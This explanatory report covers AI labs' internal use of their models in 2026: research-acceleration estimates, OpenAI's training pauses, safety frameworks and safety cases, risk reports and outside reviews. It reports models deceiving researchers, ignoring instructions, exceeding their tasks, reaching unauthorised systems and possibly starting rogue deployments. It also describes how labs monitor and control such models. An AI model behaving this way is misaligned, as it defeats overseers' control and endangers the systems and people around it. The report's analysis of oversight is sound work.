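Researchers are among an AI company's scarcest resources. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab can pull ahead of its competitors by automating researchers' work, then use the better models that result to extend its lead. Selling the same model would let rivals use it for their own research. Labs may therefore reduce outside access as their models become more useful for building AI, and may never release some of them.

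This incentive makes a lab a less reliable judge of its own safety. The lab benefits from faster research, while people outside it bear much of the risk from a stolen or misaligned model. A lab can sincerely conclude that internal use is safe enough, but it has a strong reason to want that answer. The strength of this incentive depends partly on how much AI speeds up research, and the labs' figures on this differ widely.

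When asked, Anthropic's technical staff reported roughly a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the weakness of self-reports in general. In its own survey, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had made them about three times as fast, at the median, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. These figures can differ because people may speed up tasks that aren't worth much.

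Measuring productivity by the amount of code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

Anthropic's August risk report gave a more cautious figure for its research as a whole. According to Benzinga, the company said that AI had made the work significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its models now scored too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup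 and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

A fourfold gain for staff and a less than twofold gain for the lab can both be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve through more computing power as well as better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. She assumes, very simply, that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in that search. The rate of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour. If *L* is how many times more labour AI in effect supplies, and *s* is the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms, the overall speed-up is about:

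1 + *s* × (√*L* − 1)

Cotra's estimates imply that *s* is between one half and two thirds. With *L* = 4, algorithms improve twice as fast, but overall progress is only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take roughly six to nine times as much labour, and Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. She notes that Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold by the autumn. The formula is too simple to be conclusive, but it shows why a lab can find a model very useful even though its overall progress speeds up much less.

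The most direct outside measurement came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared the growth of scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmarks, before and after October 2025. The ratio was 1.9, but only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

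METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7 times speed-up from AI alone, which is still compatible with Anthropic's August statement. But METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. Readers cannot check that evidence, and its removal shows that Anthropic cares about not speeding up its rivals.

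Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Including the internal models makes the faster trend much clearer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research, although Anthropic had said they had not.

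OpenAI has measured how often its agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. In September, it explained that an AI classifier judged the outcomes and sorted tasks by how long they would take a person, leaving out those with unclear results. In November, a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) said that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

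These figures do not show that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because the work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck. The computing power OpenAI devotes to agents is better evidence that they are valuable. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. OpenAI does not pay list prices, but it could have used that computing power for customers or other experiments.

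Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building better AI a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

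The October finding deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on measured results. But the trend could have stayed steady even if AI helped. If discoveries were getting harder to make, progress might have slowed without that help, and an index of past and present models cannot show whether it would have.

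## When have labs slowed training or internal use itself?

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI. Between July and October 2026, the company paused staff access to one model, stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, held back its largest planned run, and then stopped training and testing its strongest models for eleven days. It kept other work going, and it usually told the public about a pause late or after it had ended. Anthropic had once promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

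### What the safety policies require

Labs made written commitments to slow training or internal use well before they had to act on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across companies, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the lab has protections ready. METR adds that each policy is different, so the exact wording matters.

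OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is at the High level if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and at the Critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind. The requirements at each level depend on the kind of capability.

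| Capability | What OpenAI must do at High | What OpenAI must do at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Secure the model; protect against misuse before outside release | Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | Secure the model; protect against misuse before outside release; protect against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | The same |
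| AI self-improvement | Secure the model | The same |

Cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High automatically adds a condition on internal use. Self-improvement has the weakest requirements, although it is the category most closely tied to what a lab does with its own models. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then guard the model against theft, but this category does not limit how widely staff may use it. A separate clause calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model at High in any category can also carry out long tasks on its own.

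OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is far higher. It requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months in which each full generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A lab could automate much of its research before meeting either condition.

OpenAI's framework does cover internal systems. The company has to assess agents that only its staff use if they substantially advance the frontier of AI capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the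 competitor.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the EU's AI Act. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds of computing power, and it applies to internally deployed models only in some cases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for some years the best-known promise to stop training. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies were doing. The version it adopted in February 2026 no longer commits it to pausing alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed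 it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised more regular reporting, including the risk reports, one of which later disclosed Model 2.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, replied that without fixed thresholds danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that obliged anyone to stop. Another problem with Anthropic's argument is that every lab can make it. If each lab will pause only when the others do, or only when it is sure of its lead, then no lab will pause in a close race, when a pause would matter most.

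Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a year-long halt, which would probably make a lab fall behind, than against a two-week halt to fix a particular weakness. OpenAI made two such short halts within a few months and still launched new models between them.

### The July and August pauses

Both of OpenAI's main pauses followed security incidents in which its models reached systems or networks they were not supposed to reach. The July incident, which affected Hugging Face, led to the first pause.

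OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs individually to decide which could resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

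It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more jobs. The pause affected some training of Astra, the company's next major model, and smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. The announcement on 18 August described the two weeks in the past tense, so the pause had apparently ended by then.

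The public heard about Astra itself much faster. After several days of testing, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It gave the news first to Axios, which published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) the same day. OpenAI said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

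Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading lab to publicly slow a model over its hacking ability. OpenAI limited its own use of Astra, at least for a while. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview over similar abilities, but its staff kept using it.

The limits were partial. By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements and was running, while "a significant number" of other jobs waited for OpenAI to move them to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment research. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather evidence about how its models behaved.

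It is debatable whether this satisfied the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra may have reached Critical before that update, leaving OpenAI with no published standard for handling such a model. In that situation, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI instead slowed development by stopping the jobs that did not meet the controls it was then introducing.

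On a generous reading, OpenAI met its obligation once it had specified the controls, and work that complied with them could continue. It had also not yet decided that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical. A stricter reader could argue that the rule required a complete stop while OpenAI worked out the standard, and that if the rule did allow what happened, it only weakly constrains the company. On either reading, the length of a halt depends on how quickly OpenAI can write and apply a standard it judges good enough.

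Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had started revising its safety framework, most of which dated back to 2023, and stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the July incident. Jakob Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters about "an incredible feeling of urgency" to raise standards across the industry and prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

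OpenAI's reasons are hard to separate because it cited the incident, Astra's abilities and fast internal progress together, but the measures seem to have had somewhat different triggers. OpenAI spent most of the two-week pause repairing research systems after the incident, and the limits on Astra followed from the test results. It tied the hold on its largest run to a lack of evidence that its models were aligned. That hold is the most informative about how the company judged risk, because it concerned training a stronger model and had no direct connection with who could buy it.

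### What OpenAI changed before it resumed

OpenAI's monitoring previously focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

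OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the highest-priority alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. A model could therefore do something seriously wrong for most of an hour before anyone was expected to stop it. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Committing that much computing power is better evidence of concern than a statement would be.

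On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also said it considered its safeguards sufficient for release. It would soon let most customers use Astra but restrict the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and later to defenders in its Daybreak Blue programme.

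OpenAI went from "we cannot rule out" to "we plan to release" in three and a half weeks. It based its confidence on two groups of results. In tests of whether users could trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second group concerned Astra's own behavior. Using the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident, OpenAI tested whether a model would try to compromise the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

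A fall from 56% to zero is a large improvement if the test measures what it appears to measure. The main doubt is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In its later training guidelines, OpenAI tells researchers to track this possibility. The company also designed and ran the tests itself.

OpenAI disclosed in the same post that it had restarted its largest frontier reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after introducing the new requirements. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI resumed work on Astra's successors before it had released Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

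### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the October launch for safety reasons. OpenAI had expected the new model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. But in internal testing, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

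OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI had delayed Astra chiefly because those models were so good at hacking. Less than a month before the cancellation, OpenAI had praised Astra for respecting restrictions and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on both points. Good results for one model evidently do not guarantee good results for its successor, even when the same company trains both within a short time.

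The change of reason also matters for internal use, because cancelling a launch does not protect a lab's own staff and systems from a model that deceives its testers and exceeds its permissions.

Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted to know more about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release, and argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. This matters because a lab that has cancelled one version will want to fix the fault and release the next.

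Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He pointed out that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, thought slowing down was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable rules. None of the three asked OpenAI to stop using the model internally.

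News of the cancelled launch came out at almost the same time as news of another pause in training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October, after the second of the incidents. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the announcement to 29 September, Beijing time. According to the report, OpenAI said it had paused training on its newest models as accounts accumulated of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The public therefore learned of the pause about nine days after it began and only a few days before it ended.

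OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch and its pause were separate decisions, and together they don't show that the company stopped working on the model because it was unsafe. The cancellation kept that one model from the public, with no new date set, while the pause stopped training and testing across the company's strongest models until OpenAI was satisfied with its containment.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but restarted training, and its staff kept using more AI. By its own figures, the median researcher used about four times as much in October as in mid-August. That growth spanned the September pause, so it's very unlikely that the company was restraining internal use in general. The growth doesn't show that staff were using Astra. OpenAI may have shelved it, kept it for research into what had gone wrong, trained it further, or given it to staff under supervision.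 The cancellation is compatible with all of these, and they carry very different risks.

Anthropic has also said that it delayed a pretraining run for security reasons. That delay came earlier in development than any of OpenAI's pauses, which affected the later training of models that already had weights. However, it is hard to conclude much from the statement without more detail, because a company might improve its security before an expensive run out of fear of catastrophe or to protect a commercial asset.

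| Episode | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model, July | Staff access | Other internal models; limited access returned later | Failures during monitored use that tests had missed | 20 July, after the pause began |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, July to August | Two weeks of training on models meant for deployment | Smaller-scale work afterwards, under stricter controls | The July incident | 18 August, in the past tense |
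| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Internal jobs that fell short of new security rules | Jobs that met the rules | Possible Critical hacking ability | 7 August, within a day |
| OpenAI, largest planned run, until 28 August | The run itself | Smaller-scale training and tests | Need for more evidence of alignment and security | Hold: 18 August; restart: 1 September |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The planned October launch | Not established for this model | Deception, ignored instructions and unauthorised actions in tests | About 29 September |
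| OpenAI, strongest models, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation | Internal use in general | The September incident | About 29 September |
| Anthropic, pretraining run | The start of the run, for a time | Not established | Security | In a later statement |

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI published the guidelines on safety cases for training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI called the idea an "aspirational north star" for AI and acknowledged that each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, so the same rigour is difficult to reach.

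OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning. A training team would have to prepare its documentation before starting or continuing a frontier run, so it would have to consider safety even if the company didn't plan to sell the model. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover alignment training, isolation and real-time monitoring. For alignment training, the team would, for example, use AI agents to find and repair faulty practice tasks that let a model earn rewards without doing the work. The company would also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal deployment.

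Someone outside the training team then looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Next, several senior people review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Discovering a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. 凤凰网 reports that the leaders responsible for a run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

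Under the guidelines, if a model turns out to be misaligned, the company should also be able to trace where it has used that model's output, for instance as training data or to grade another model, and remove the effects. This could limit the misaligned model's influence on its successors, which a release decision cannot do. Tracing depends on keeping records from the start, because it is hard to do afterwards if the output of many models is mixed in the training data.

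The individual vetoes look like the strongest part of the proposal, because a single reviewer could stop a run. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which the company's leaders may overrule. But all the reviewers named in the proposal are OpenAI employees, and most of them share responsibility for how quickly its research advances. The board's Safety and Security Committee would see the safety cases, and auditors would get enough access to check them. At the time of the report, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep changing them.

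In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) criticises using safety cases to control the speed of AI development. In the version Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development until it has dealt with their objections. Westover argues that checking deployments misses other dangers, such as the theft of research methods, and tends to slow development too late. Westover compares this to a driver heading for a cliff who plans to stop only near the edge, and then finds that the brakes work more slowly than expected.

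This objection only partly applies to OpenAI's guidelines because they also cover training. They are more vulnerable to Westover's other main objection, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. People would then judge safety by intuition while under heavy pressure to continue, and companies could carry on as before with a stamp of approval. OpenAI partly concedes this point in its own comparison with aviation and nuclear power. An engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but the Astra case rested largely on how the model had behaved in tests, and the next version behaved differently.

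Westover also sees a perverse incentive: a company that can lose permission because its models behave badly has less reason to run them on tasks where they might. OpenAI's rules for automatic pauses and public reports after serious incidents could create a similar incentive, since a company that looks less hard for problems would have fewer pauses.

Westover does not reject risk assessment, and admits that relying on safety cases could also pause AI development for too long. The suggested stopgap is to restrict internal use directly, for example with a law that forbids companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research, or that limits the computing power they spend on that research. Neither rule would require anyone to prove that a model was safe. The six-month rule would also burden the labs far more than anything OpenAI had done by the autumn, because researchers would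 have to wait half a year to use each new model.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

In November OpenAI formalized part of this by requiring a model to pass safety reviews before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The reviews before staff use are the more unusual, because they allow someone to refuse internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework had placed few conditions on internal deployment below the Critical level.

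OpenAI also changed how it trains. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now runs in environments without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 30-minute limits of August are not directly comparable, because they covered the earlier steps of raising an alert and deciding how to respond.

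OpenAI's stage reviews and safety cases remain voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help the industry agree on better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. For now, OpenAI sets the criteria for passing its own reviews and can change them.

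## What can outsiders learn about training and internal use, and how soon?

Outsiders don't normally observe OpenAI's stage reviews. They learn about training and internal use, at OpenAI or any other lab, mostly from documents the labs write about themselves, a few invited reviewers, disclosures after something has gone wrong, and journalists. Regulators receive some reports that the public never sees.

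### System cards

Labs usually publish a system card when they release a model, so they would not normally publish a card for a model they never release. Anthropic made an exception for Mythos Preview, but published the card six weeks after staff had started using the model.

Labs tend to describe internal use in general terms. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". They also cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug one of Codex's own training runs. These statements indicate that models were helping to build models, but not how much of the work they did or how closely people checked it.

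Tying disclosure to releases leaves another gap. Staff may use a model for months on research or testing unrelated to the next product, and Charnock and colleagues point out that this use may go unreported. Customers can test a card's claims about a released model's abilities, but not its claims about what employees did with the model or how well the lab was monitoring it.

### Risk reports

Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, whether or not it is releasing a model. Anthropic described the February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including its safeguards and the models that only its staff use. Anyone can read the public version, and at least 200 employees receive the full text.

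The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a report every three to six months, covering events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. One such report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, the earliest cutoff allowed.

These rules allow a delay of almost seven months between the start of internal use and the next report. If Anthropic published a report on 1 January that covered events to 2 December, and staff began using a new model on 3 December, the next report might not appear until 1 July. Anthropic has to publish sooner if it decides that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days from that decision, not from the start of internal use.

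The same test determines which internal models a regular report must include. Anthropic must include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Below that level, the company judges whether a new model is risky enough to qualify, and it may include others voluntarily. A lab could therefore make several modest improvements in a row without any one of them requiring disclosure.

The reports also have no separate section on hacking by users, the main reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic organises them around misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and thezvi finds the omission odd. He was still grateful for the August report, because it contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

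Anthropic's own experts draft each report, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy approve it. The company discloses where it has removed material from the public version and tries to briefly explain why. In August, it also published Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. According to thezvi, the review raised the same concern he had, that Anthropic's training might have made its models look good on the tests it uses to check them. Companies rarely publish this kind of criticism, but a review by the company's own model is no substitute for an independent one.

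Readers can miss published information in a long document. The Next Web observed that most coverage of Anthropic's 186-page August report led with the higher misalignment rating. The publication thought the most serious disclosure came in a later section, where Anthropic described the missing bioweapon filters on contractors' chats.

### Outside reviews

Anthropic has let METR examine several of its risk assessments. METR's review of the February report's section on automated research shows how much a reader of the public version can miss. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It argued that the model could not easily do the job of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to measure further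 progress, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45%, which is not "very low", would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

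METR also thought that the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the main question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent them follow-up messages, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its public report, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. Without access to unpublished material, METR would probably not have found the error.

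METR's larger objection was that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. AI could carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A model kept inside the lab would have no such public record, so a reviewer would have to rely much more on the lab's own evidence, which METR had found too weak in this case.

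The review also came too late for outsiders to learn much from it about Anthropic's best model. Anthropic shared supporting material on 6 March, and METR published its review on 8 May. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks, and METR noted that neither the report nor its review applied to that model. METR (2026) had been quicker with Anthropic's 11 February report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, publishing its assessment on 12 March.

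Reviewers also work on terms that the lab sets. Anthropic could veto publication of the review of its February report, although it removed nothing. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. The three reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the August report. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

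Anthropic promises reviewers more freedom than that. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how the company handled the review. But its policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers can decide whether both conditions apply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report.

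For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. From 16 February to 16 March, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them hard to shut down, though it expected this to become substantially easier for them in the following months.

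The companies had no right to approve the final publication, but they could leave the project silently any time before approving the use of their information, and they could remove or anonymise private details. METR acknowledged that it needed good relations with them. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to its conclusions. The publication was still far better evidence about internal use than a lab's account of itself, but it is probably somewhat more favourable to the companies than the full facts would be. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

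Reviewers can also test a lab's controls directly. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Such tests were rare when Gomez, Buick and colleagues surveyed the field in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They found that outside checks mostly covered particular abilities and safeguards, and largely left out internal use before release. They also warned that assurance about a model goes out of date quickly, while rules about access and oversight change more slowly. This favours examining a lab's general controls over its models, since an internal model may have changed by the time anyone publishes a review of it.

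### Incidents, leaks and the press

Labs can disclose an incident quickly once they know about it, but they do not always know. Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests only when it reviewed old test runs after the July incident at OpenAI. It reported three incidents among 141,006 runs.

That is one incident in about 47,000 runs, but the figure is hard to interpret. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the company had not fully explained which models, period and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the incidents were concentrated in the newest models, which would make the average misleading. The office also asked whether Anthropic could now say that there had been no other incidents, and how close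 one model had come to obtaining funds.

Leaks can inform the public before a lab publishes anything, as the leaked blog post about Mythos did. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. This gave outsiders a rare indication of how many models a lab may have that it does not sell. But leaks depend on luck and usually do not explain what the models were for.

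Journalists can sometimes get that explanation, as Axios did for Model 2. Anonymous employees can also reveal worries that their company would not publish, as Mills's two dozen sources did in November. But readers cannot question those sources or see the test results behind their fears, and alarmed employees may be more willing to talk than their colleagues. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

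The delays in 2026 ranged from days to months:

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff start using Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April, six weeks later, after a leak | System card |
| Anthropic staff use Model 2 | By 15 July | 14 August, at least 30 days later | Risk report |
| Bioweapon filters missing from contractors' chats at Anthropic | May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026, about four months after the gap closed | Risk report |
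| METR finds flaws in Anthropic's February argument on automated research | March and April | 8 May | Outside review |
| OpenAI pauses its strongest models' training | 20 September | About 29 September, nine days later | Company announcement |

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that cover internal use. The EU's are in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues list most of these rules by section. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the law's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

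| Rule | Duty on internal use | Who receives it | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, and for reviewing safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company | Public | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's SB 53 | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter | State authorities only | As above |
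| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight | Public | 72 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Summarise risk from internal use every quarter | State authorities only | As above |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 7.1 | Describe how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | EU regulators | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

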